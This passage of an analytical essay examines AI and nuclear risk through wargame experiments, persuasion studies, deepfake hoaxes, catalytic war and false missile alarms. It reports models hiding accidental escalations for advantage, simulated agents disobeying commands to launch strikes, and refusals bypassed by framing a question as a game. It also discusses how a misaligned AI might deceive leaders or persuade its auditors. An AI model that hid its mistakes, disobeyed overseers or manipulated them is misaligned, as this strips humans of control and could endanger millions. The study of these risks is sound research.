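The 95 percent figure for nuclear use may include games in which no weapon was detonated. Payne counts every game in which a model reached 450 or higher, and that range includes two threats against cities, at 850 and 950, that involve no explosion. Payne mentions three threats against cities made before either side had crossed the 450 threshold. Strikes may have followed in those games, so the true share could still be 95 percent. The only game clearly without nuclear use is the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond a hint that it was considering nuclear weapons.

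Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than counting by move. The models made about 650 choices. Payne's appendix lists only 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, which leaves out those that ended a game. Even if both sides' final choices in all 21 games had been nuclear, the total would be roughly one choice in nine. A rate per game is arguably the right measure for nuclear war, since one use is enough, but it can't be compared with the results of an experiment that counts single answers.

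The tactical results are still not reassuring. The models typically discussed limited nuclear strikes as a bargaining tool and treated only total annihilation as something to avoid. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it repeatedly specified military targets. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of all nuclear-level moves, which include mere signals, and after 18 percent of those at 450 or above.

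### Accidents that no model admitted

Eighteen of the 21 games had at least one accident, and accidents affected 46 turns. The program notified the model responsible for each accident and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some saw an advantage in not disclosing it. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, because the opponent might think both were planned. The opposing models generally interpreted accidents as aggression.

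In a real crisis, silence about an accident could be disastrous, because the other side would respond to an attack that nobody had ordered. But the game gave the models little reason to disclose accidents. Opponents had already seen signals that didn't match actions, so they might not have believed an explanation, and a reputation for recklessness could help a player win. In the two accidents that led to all-out war, the game ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no turn in which to explain what had happened. The finding shows only that these models did not volunteer the truth about an accident when given just a reminder. Payne did not test whether a firm instruction to disclose accidents would have changed this.

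### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Six months after Payne's study, Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, published an experiment that used many separate questions instead of a few long games like Payne's. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from building them. The researchers put real countries into the scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

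The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider the low rate of use consistent with the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. They worry more that officials will come to see nuclear threats as normal if their software suggests them this often.

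The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers depended more on which country they advised than on how the crisis was framed. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. The researchers decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the rate for three of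 the eight, by at most 8 percentage points.

### How much the set-up decides

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments and in a third with a different design. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country, the only one with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a board game. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, that a launch would win immediately, and that the enemy could not retaliate, but it did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2's behavior across the three experiments is hard to summarize as a single tendency.

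| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real nuclear-armed state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a fictional power for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear-armed side on the final move | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, but differences in counting can't explain a spread this wide. In Touchent's English version, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs even when its side was certain to win without launching.

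Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, can matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of those unnecessary cases when Touchent wrote the prompt in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent.

Payne's rules favor escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, threats against cities carry their full value only after one side has crossed the nuclear threshold, and civilian deaths don't affect who wins. Payne tells the models in one scenario that failure to strike first means "certain destruction," and in another that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but a state facing annihilation must consider all options. A model that escalated was at least partly responding to the way the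 game was set up.

In response to the charge that he primed the models, Payne argues that a recognizable historical setting lets them draw on what they have learned, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently under identical instructions, so the instructions can't have determined the outcome. The last argument is his strongest, but it shows only that the choice of model matters. The same prompt could still have made all three models escalate more, by different amounts. His deadline games suggest how much a change of scenario can alter one model's behavior.

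War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes another crisis game that supports the same conclusion. Its designers had read Payne and Rivera and expected escalation. In the first two rounds, the players set their own agendas, and two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute avoided war both times, though the first round included nuclear demonstrations. In the second, they avoided war even after the designers had given one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

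Elbaum and Panter reran the Rivera game with Mistral-7B to test ways to reduce escalation. They chose this small model, which had little safety training, as a hard test. Lowering its "temperature," a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent. Even with the best prompt, countries ended the game more hostile than they began it.

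Elbaum and Panter's results are too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model, with ten runs for each setting. They also acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a country achieved its aims, so the scores can't be used to distinguish wise restraint from capitulation. And if adding a sentence or two can make a model more cautious, the same method can probably make it more aggressive. An official who wants to hear about nuclear options is unlikely to add the cautious wording.

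### No stakes and few human players

Players in a wargame may take risks that a real leader would not, because nobody dies. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes a similar suggestion that AI models may not understand "stakes" as humans do.

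Neither people nor models face real consequences in a game, so the useful comparison is between the two in the same game. Payne instead calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards." Almost any game with nuclear use will look bad by that measure. Payne concedes that the historical record may make humans look more restrained than they are, because it contains only crises that ended without nuclear use and the taboo against nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it looks. His study had no human players. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and list this as a limitation. Lamparth and colleagues had human players but gave them no nuclear options. These studies don't show whether language models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons in the same simulated crisis.

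The absence of stakes in a simulation may matter less for a model than for a person. A president knows when a crisis is real, but a model would receive a real crisis as text, much as it receives a game. Models may still treat the two differently. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

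A game may therefore overstate how willing a model would be to recommend nuclear use to an official who asked plainly. It also shows how easily an official could get around a refusal by presenting a crisis as a game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of models' military decisions, notes that a simulation's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement it involves. Touchent's board game is very abstract, with a fictional resource and no mention of victims.

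### Playing a part

Language models learn from human writing, which includes fiction about nuclear war and decades of Cold War strategy. A model that plays a national leader may be continuing a familiar kind of story, and Payne's game made this more likely by giving each leader a personality. President Alpha, a young, charismatic, Harvard-educated intellectual, is recognizably Kennedy, and Premier Beta, who rose from humble origins and keeps his adversaries guessing, is recognizably Khrushchev.

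Some of Payne's evidence for the models' own "strategic personalities" repeats the character profiles they were given. Premier Beta's profile describes his decision-making as "intuitive with bravado." Gemini used the same phrase for its own style, which it called a tool that it used intentionally, and Payne takes this as a sign of self-awareness. Claude also spoke of its unpredictable reputation when it played Beta. Payne notes that the profile had described Beta as unpredictable, but he presents such remarks as examples of strategic reasoning. The remarks are better evidence that the models could play a role. The profiles don't fully explain the models' behavior, though, since GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played the same two leaders in very different ways.

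The effect of strategy texts is harder to establish. Payne thinks Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable may explain why the models resisted total war but not first use. Touchent's results suggest that other texts could have the opposite effect. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it brought up moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing, including films and comics about the bomb, associates nuclear war more strongly with its victims. Both explanations are plausible, but they remain guesses because neither researcher could inspect the models' training data.

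### From the games to a real crisis

The models in Payne's study carried out their own decisions, and no government is known to have planned to let an AI do that. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios. He thinks his results matter because militaries already use such models to advise human strategists and shape their discussions. According to TechSpot, he also stressed that the study does not prove that current systems are dangerous.

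The experiments give good reason not to let a language model launch weapons. Even a 2 percent rate of nuclear use would be intolerable in a system that could act on its own advice. Orders might not be a reliable safeguard. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than Rivera's and found that simulated agents sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. But none of these experiments tested whether a model would try to start a war unprompted.

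It is less clear how a model would behave as an adviser, and the role alone doesn't make it cautious. Touchent's models and those in the benchmark all acted as advisers, but most of Touchent's recommended launching, while the benchmark's almost never recommended nuclear use. Whether a leader would follow the advice is a separate question. The best-supported concern is that a model's recommendation could change if an official asked again, changed the language or added a deadline, and the official would not know this.

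Studies also partly agree on when models use nuclear weapons. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran more realistic scenarios hundreds of times, including an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose a conventional war. It usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

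Keay's tabletop exercises with people pointed to the same threshold, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because he had given the model lessons from wargames. But GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a very different game. A language model advising the losing side in a war might therefore suggest nuclear options to leaders when they were most tempted to use them.

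The researchers tested general-purpose models, but a military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change how strong that effect is in practice. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested, and want each one to have its own independent evaluation.

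## Persuading or deceiving leaders into war

An AI with no official role could still influence a decision about nuclear weapons. It could contact the people who make or shape that decision, or plant material where they will see it, and lead them toward a war that the facts don't justify. It might deceive them, for example into believing that an enemy is about to attack. It might also persuade them to change their view of what to do, possibly using only true statements. A misaligned AI might try this for its own ends, or a government or terrorist group might use an AI to do it.

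### From a message to a launch order

An attempt to persuade or deceive a leader into nuclear war can succeed only if five things happen. A message must reach someone who has authority over nuclear weapons, or who influences someone with that authority. The recipient must believe it, and that belief must survive checks by staff and comparison with other sources. The belief must then change the leader's decision, and the leader must act before a correction arrives.

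If each step had a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole attempt would succeed about 3 percent of the time. These odds are invented, since nobody has the data to estimate real ones, but they show why evidence about one step, such as how convincing an AI can be, isn't enough to judge how dangerous the pathway is. The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. In a crisis, an alarming message is easier to believe, officials have less time to check it, and leaders are readier to act on it, so an attempt that would be hopeless at other times might have a real chance.

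A forged message claiming that missiles are in flight would conflict with data from American satellites and radar, so the deceiver would have to corrupt that data too. A false report about an enemy's intentions is harder to disprove, because no sensor can detect a plan. But it gives a leader less reason to use nuclear weapons immediately rather than raise the alert level, telephone the other government, or wait. Forged messages are therefore more likely to start or worsen a crisis than to produce a launch order on their own.

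A crisis that begins this way could grow without further lies. Herman Kahn (1960), the strategist whose escalation ladder Payne adapted, described in *Daedalus* how one side might respond to an ambiguous warning with a precaution, such as an alert. The other side takes the alert for preparation to attack and responds with its own precaution. That seems to confirm the first side's fears, and the cycle continues until neither can back out. Kahn was writing about false alarms, but a forged message could start the same cycle.

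### Catalytic war

Deception by an outsider is the modern form of an older fear, known as "catalytic war." The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed by it. According to political scientist James Johnson's essay *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, Cold War strategists mainly worried that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other.

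Few of them thought catalytic war likely. Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could start, roughly in order of probability, and put catalytic war last, behind accident, a game of chicken, deliberate calculation and escalation. He thought an "ambitious" or "desperate" third nation might be the catalyst. An ambitious one might hope to rise once its stronger rivals had ruined each other, while a desperate one might want to draw a great power into a war it was losing. The idea was taken seriously enough for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* to publish Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), but no such war ever happened.

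Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, accepts that many people considered the idea unworkable and argues that technology has changed this. A terrorist group was never likely to get a nuclear weapon with which to set off a larger war. It might now be able to provoke one with forged evidence and cyberattacks instead. Johnson's essay for the Modern War Institute illustrates the argument with three fictional scenarios:

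- A non-state group secretly attacks two rival states in cyberspace. Each blames the other, and one of them strikes first because it expects an attack.
- A third party floods social media and public mapping sites with false evidence that a state is moving its mobile nuclear launchers. The state's rival responds with what it believes is a preemptive strike.
- A state hires hackers to forge a video of one country's commanders planning a first strike on another, and they leak it into the second country's AI-assisted intelligence system. The second country attacks, and the first quickly escalates.

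These scenarios make a good case that trying to provoke a war has become easier. They are much less convincing about whether an attempt would succeed, because in each of them the victim attacks with little or no investigation. Johnson justifies this by arguing that leaders in a crisis assume the worst and investigate less carefully. But he concedes that, in the launcher scenario, technical analysis might expose the fake, or the accused state might privately reassure its rival. The danger depends on how often either would happen, which can't be determined from the scenarios.

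These scenarios also leave out politics. In *Politically unthinkable*, Michaels (2024) complains that scenarios of nuclear use generally don't address what political purpose it would serve. He quotes a group of experts who said in 1983 that strategists "often leave out the political developments that might lead to the use of force." A country called State B has no history, allies or war aims, so a reader can't judge whether it would rather strike at once or wait a day. Johnson's real example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, which involved terrorism, disputed territory, implicit nuclear threats and a great deal of misinformation on social media. It was dangerous but ended without nuclear use.

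Recent writers define catalytic escalation in different ways. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines it as a nuclear war between two actors that a third triggers by interfering with either one's command system. The paper adds that a more confused information environment would give third parties more opportunities to do this. In most of this literature, the third party is a state or a terrorist group. A misaligned AI could take its place, but it would not necessarily share the motives Kahn had in mind, and deterrence might not work on it as it would on a government that feared discovery.

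### Hoaxes that reached officials

The closest thing to a real test of this pathway came in November 2008, long before AI could fake a voice. During the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Zardari's staff reportedly put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan then placed its air force on high alert. When Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, contacted Mukherjee, he said he had made no such call. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison.

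If *Dawn* was right, a prisoner with a telephone came closer to starting a catalytic war than any Cold War government is known to have done. His message reached Pakistan's president, he or his advisers believed it, and the military went on alert. The deception worked because India had just suffered a major attack, which gave Pakistan good reason to expect a threat. It went no further because the alert left time for a correction and a third government could talk to both sides. Nothing suggests that Pakistan came close to using nuclear weapons over the call.

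In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel should remember Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry said the story was false, and neither country is known to have moved any forces. A brief check would have exposed the story, because it attributed the threat to a man who was no longer Israel's defense minister. Asif's reply shows that a crude fake can fool a senior official. But an order to the armed forces has to pass through other people, unlike a minister's post on Twitter.

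*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, warns that a deepfake, a realistic fake recording made with AI, could one day convince the leader of a nuclear state that an enemy's first strike was under way. The article describes two earlier deepfakes of leaders at war. A widely shared video in 2022 appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another deepfake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted Russian state television to declare a full mobilization.

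That deception would be much harder. Both videos were aimed mainly at the public and imitated well-known men making announcements, which either man could contradict by appearing on camera. A forged recording of a private conversation between generals would be harder to refute, because there is no public version to compare it with. But an intelligence service would want to know how anyone had obtained it.

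In July 2025, the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and contact three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. American officials described the attempts as unsuccessful. Two months earlier, days after India and Pakistan had stopped fighting, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of Britain's *Daily Telegraph*, which was reportedly AI-generated. Pakistani journalists soon exposed the fake. It gave Dar no reason to escalate, because it flattered Pakistan and did not warn of any threat.

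AI Frontiers goes further, claiming that such tools have already misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers. It reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, and that the conflict with Iran, like those in Ukraine and Gaza, has included campaigns to make false information go viral. But sharing a fake image is only weak evidence that a leader was deceived by it, since he may have liked its message or an assistant may run his account. None of these cases shows AI-generated material changing a decision about nuclear forces.

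Deepfake technology has made such attempts easier. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any actor in a conflict can now, for the first time, produce realistic audio, video and text of the other side's leaders. The caller in 2008 had to imitate a foreign minister himself, while someone with modern software could imitate many officials at once and keep trying until one attempt arrived at a bad moment. But officials who receive many fakes may become more suspicious of any unexpected message.

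### How persuasive AI has become

Researchers know more about persuasion than about any of the other steps. The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper compares AI models with very capable human persuaders, using 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

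In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, with instructions to rely on information.

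The researchers helped the humans substantially by letting the debaters choose the ten policy issues and by offering prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in most groups. Each figure below is the average change in opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
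| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions only | About 13 |

No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the human's group.

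The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it went from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

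The fourth experiment tested whether people would also give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the earlier conversations and five months after the later ones. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

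### Why this says little about a launch order

Moving a rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale is very different from getting someone to order a nuclear strike. Participants risked nothing by changing their answer, and those who donated gave away at most a pound they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ when the stakes are higher. The result is also an average across thousands of people, so it can't be used to predict whether one particular person will reverse a decision, and a deceiver can't freely choose who that person is. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and a president's senior advisers know a great deal about nuclear strategy.

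The conditions that gave the AI its advantage would also be missing during an apparent attack. It needed a median of 14 minutes to deliver a large volume of text. Under Blair's timetable, the president would have seven minutes to deliberate and would spend most of them listening to officers and advisers on a conference call. An AI that had to make its case in a few sentences would lose the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

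Persuading someone of an opinion also differs from persuading them of a fact. Whether Britain should adopt a policy is partly a matter of values, and an AI can win agreement by supplying reasons. Whether Russia has launched missiles is a factual question, and infrared satellites and radar are designed to detect launches. Persuasion could matter more where the facts are unclear and people disagree about what they mean, such as whether an enemy's exercise is cover for an attack.

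Some findings carry over to officials. If ordinary people can't tell which of an AI's claims are false, officials may have the same difficulty outside their own field. The experiments used typed conversation, which is also how officials use chatbots in their work. The humans and AIs in the study were strangers to the participants, and an AI that impersonated a trusted colleague might be more persuasive, though the study did not test this.

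Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with misaligned aims could use persuasion on its auditors. This is easier to imagine than an AI persuading a president to launch, because an auditor might spend hours reading what the AI writes and would only have to approve something routine. Persuading auditors could contribute to a loss of control over the AI even if no message reached a nuclear command.

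### Advisers, rival sources and hotlines

When a leader receives a false message, advisers can usually ask where it came from, and intelligence agencies can compare it with intercepted communications and satellite images. A forged video of generals planning an attack would be suspicious if their forces were doing nothing unusual. To defeat these checks, a deceiver would have to forge several kinds of consistent evidence, or reach the leader when he would act without waiting for them.

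Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, favors institutional defenses against deepfakes over digital ones. The hoax call of 2008 and the hoax story of 2016 support his view, because nobody needed software to expose them. The people who had supposedly made the threats, or their government, could deny them. Simple rules, such as calling back on a known number and requiring a second source before changing an alert level, would defeat many fakes, however realistic.

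Direct lines between governments are useful for the same reason. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and India and Pakistan have a line between their military headquarters. A hotline works well for checking whether a particular official made a particular call, but less well for checking whether a country is about to attack, because a government planning a surprise attack would deny it too. Deepfakes could make hotlines less useful if leaders began to doubt that the person on the line was real.

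Correcting a false story for the public is a different problem, since public belief in it can put pressure on a leader who doesn't believe it. Johnson notes that people can accept a fake even when it is easy to debunk, and that viral material is extremely difficult to contain. But he also suggests using social media to check official threat assessments and spread accurate information. *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands*, a summary of research by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), urges social media platforms to include nuclear scenarios, such as the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, in their crisis plans.

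### When the checks are weaker

The most detailed case that these defenses could fail is in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an NTI report based on interviews with 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. Several feared attacks on the president's "information environment," from social media and news to reports from his own staff. An adversary might combine false stories, corrupted data and cyberattacks to lead a president to make what one interviewee called "good decisions based on bad information." An interviewee also imagined the president receiving phony advice, and deepfakes of people he trusted, through insecure channels.

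The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike makes it more plausible that an AI system could start a war by deceiving him, since advisers who think a report is false can't overrule him. But officers have more time to question an order when there is no warning of an attack, so deceiving the president alone would work best if it coincided with a warning that seemed to confirm the false report. A dictator may have similar legal authority, and his advisers may be more afraid to contradict him.

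A short deadline weakens all the checks. If a leader believes he must launch before missiles land, any correction has to arrive within minutes. In 2008 Pakistan's leaders had longer because they were responding to a threat of war, not missiles in flight. A deceiver can't easily create such a deadline with a message alone, but could exploit an existing one, for example by adding false reports to a real but ambiguous warning.

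Leaders' existing beliefs may matter more than the quality of a fake. Johnson cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake depends mainly on what they already believe, not on how gullible they are. He adds that leaders in a crisis tend to see what they expect to see. The hoaxes of 2008 and 2016 fit this well, because in both, Pakistani officials received false word that a country they distrusted was threatening them. The added danger is limited, though, because the more closely a false message matches what a leader already thinks, the more likely he would have acted the same way without it.

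Not every deception would push toward war. Shaw and colleagues describe three aims an attacker might have: to provoke a mistaken retaliation, to make the president doubt reports of a real attack, or to make him doubt that his own and allied forces could respond. Success at the second or third would make an American launch less likely in the short term, but it could still be dangerous, because an enemy that thought it could paralyze the president might be more willing to attack.

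### Influence over months

A slower campaign wouldn't have to persuade a president in a few minutes. Shaw and colleagues worry about the many people around nuclear forces, whose phones, purchases and social media accounts reveal far more about them than outsiders could learn about earlier generations. For comparison, they describe a meteorologist whom the Air Force sent to a station in Montana in 1969. He placed about one catalog order a year, so foreign spies had little to observe. AI could now sort through people's personal data, choose promising targets, and send each one different messages through personal accounts that no employer monitors. Screening programs look for people with poor judgement or divided loyalties, but Shaw and colleagues argue that these programs assume an adversary can't create those weaknesses later.

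There is little evidence about how well this would work. The report says that a computer can learn from as few as 500 social media actions to predict a person's behavior better than their spouse can. But the 2015 study it cites was about judging personality, and someone could have an accurate personality profile of an officer without knowing how to make him betray his duties. The report also notes that online troll farms reached an estimated 140 million Americans per month before the 2020 election, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them changed their minds. The interviews reveal what experienced people fear, but not how often such attempts would succeed.

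The danger of an influence campaign also depends on whom it influences. Launch crews need a valid presidential order, so distracting or demoralizing them would be more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one. Influencing advisers, planners or intelligence analysts would be more dangerous. If months of selective information convinced them that an enemy was preparing to strike, they might present an ambiguous event to the president as an attack. This deception would not require a forged message to the president, and it would be harder to catch because the people responsible for checking the evidence would believe it themselves.

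The effects faded in the persuasion experiments, which suggests that such a campaign would need constant reinforcement. After one conversation with an AI, only about 14 percent of the change in people's opinions remained at the later survey. Repeated conversations might preserve or strengthen the effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. A long campaign would also give the targets more chances to hear opposing arguments, and give colleagues and counterintelligence officers more chances to notice it.

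## False attack warnings and intrusion into command systems

A false report from the satellites or radars that watch for missiles would be much harder to dismiss than a forged message. Faulty equipment and human mistakes have already produced several such reports. An AI could cause more by misreading sensor data, and an intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, could create one deliberately. An intruder could also try to cut the links that carry warnings and orders, or to send a launch order, which is by far the hardest of these.

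### Four false alarms

The best-known false alarms of the missile age had four different causes.

| Date and country | What went wrong | What the system reported | Who rejected it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979, United States | Data simulating an attack got into the live warning computers at NORAD | A large Soviet missile attack, on screens at several command posts | Warning officers, because the satellite and radar sites had detected no launches |
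| June 3, 1980, United States | A cheap computer chip failed in equipment that sent NORAD's data to other command posts | Missile counts that kept changing and differed from post to post | Warning officers, because the numbers made no sense and the sensors showed nothing |
| September 26, 1983, Soviet Union | A satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines | One American ICBM launch, then four more | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, because five missiles were too few for a first strike and he distrusted the new system |
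| January 25, 1995, Russia | Norway's notice of a research rocket launch never reached the radar crews | One missile, on a path resembling an attack from a submarine | Russian officers, because further tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia |

None of these alarms led to a launch, but some prompted serious preparations to respond. In 1979 fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines in response to an alarm, and the same fault caused another three days later. In 1995 Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on, apparently for the first time in a real alert, though some specialists doubt that he came close to using it.

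In both American cases the sensors were working, and the error arose between them and the screens. Officers could therefore find out within minutes that the warnings were false by asking staff at the sensor sites what the sensors had detected. Petrov couldn't do this, because the error came from the satellites themselves and it was too early for ground radars to detect a missile coming over the horizon. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

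Petrov reasoned mainly that a real attack would have looked bigger. That reasoning helps to identify a random fault, but a forger could defeat it by showing several hundred missiles. The 1979 alarm is a better guide to what deliberate deception might look like, because people had designed the simulated attack to be realistic. Officers discovered that it was false by bypassing the computers and checking directly with the sensor sites, not from how the attack looked.

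In 1995 the radar detected a real rocket. A second radar would have detected it too, so more sensors would not have prevented the alarm. The crews needed to know that Norway had announced the launch.

The American cases were less dramatic than Petrov's, which is often told as a triumph of human instinct over a machine. They are probably more instructive, because the officers mostly followed procedures that allowed for computer error. All four cases suggest that people can catch a false warning when they have a reason to doubt the system and some evidence from outside it. Petrov's system was new and he already distrusted it, so the cases don't show that an officer would overrule a system that had been right for years.

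### What survival proves

Surviving four alarms is weak evidence that the next one will end well. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all four would have been 96 percent. At 10 percent per alarm, it would still have been 66 percent. The count alone is therefore little help in telling the two risks apart, although one is ten times the other.

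The details of these four false alarms are more reassuring than their number, because in the American cases officers found the error early and engineers then changed the equipment that had failed. Smaller false alarms were far more common. A 1980 Senate report found about 150 in eighteen months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks, and only a handful went beyond that evaluation.

But the known cases are a biased sample. If an alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it, and almost nothing is public about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. None of the four happened while the two sides were fighting each other, when officers would have been readier to believe a warning. Above all, nobody was trying to make these alarms convincing, so a record of catching random faults is weak evidence of how people would cope with an intelligent opponent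 who knew what they would check.

### When independent sensors stop being independent

Requiring satellites and radars to agree is a strong protection against false alarms because two unrelated systems rarely fail at the same moment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each system produced one convincing false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the faults were unrelated, the two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if one alarm in a hundred had a cause that fooled both systems, a simultaneous false alarm would happen about once a century. A shared weakness can therefore matter far more than how often either system makes a mistake.

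According to Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, modern warning networks depend less on any single sensor but may be more vulnerable where their data are processed. American strategic warning used to depend on a few satellites. Now many sensors contribute, so losing or corrupting one does much less damage. An attacker would need a separate way into each of several different systems, and software that compares their data could discard a reading that didn't fit. But the data now go to a few large processing centers, which use machine learning to interpret them. If someone altered the data there, officers might think that several sensors agreed when they were seeing a single corrupted output.

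Schneider considers this kind of manipulation the most dangerous cyberattack on a warning network, worse than shutting it down. She warns that even small changes could make operators distrust everything they see, and that the chance of accidental nuclear use could become "extraordinarily high." This conclusion is stronger than her argument supports, because an officer who distrusts all the data has less reason to report an attack with high confidence. It would be more dangerous if officers believed false data, or if a leader decided he could no longer rely on any warning and had to act first.

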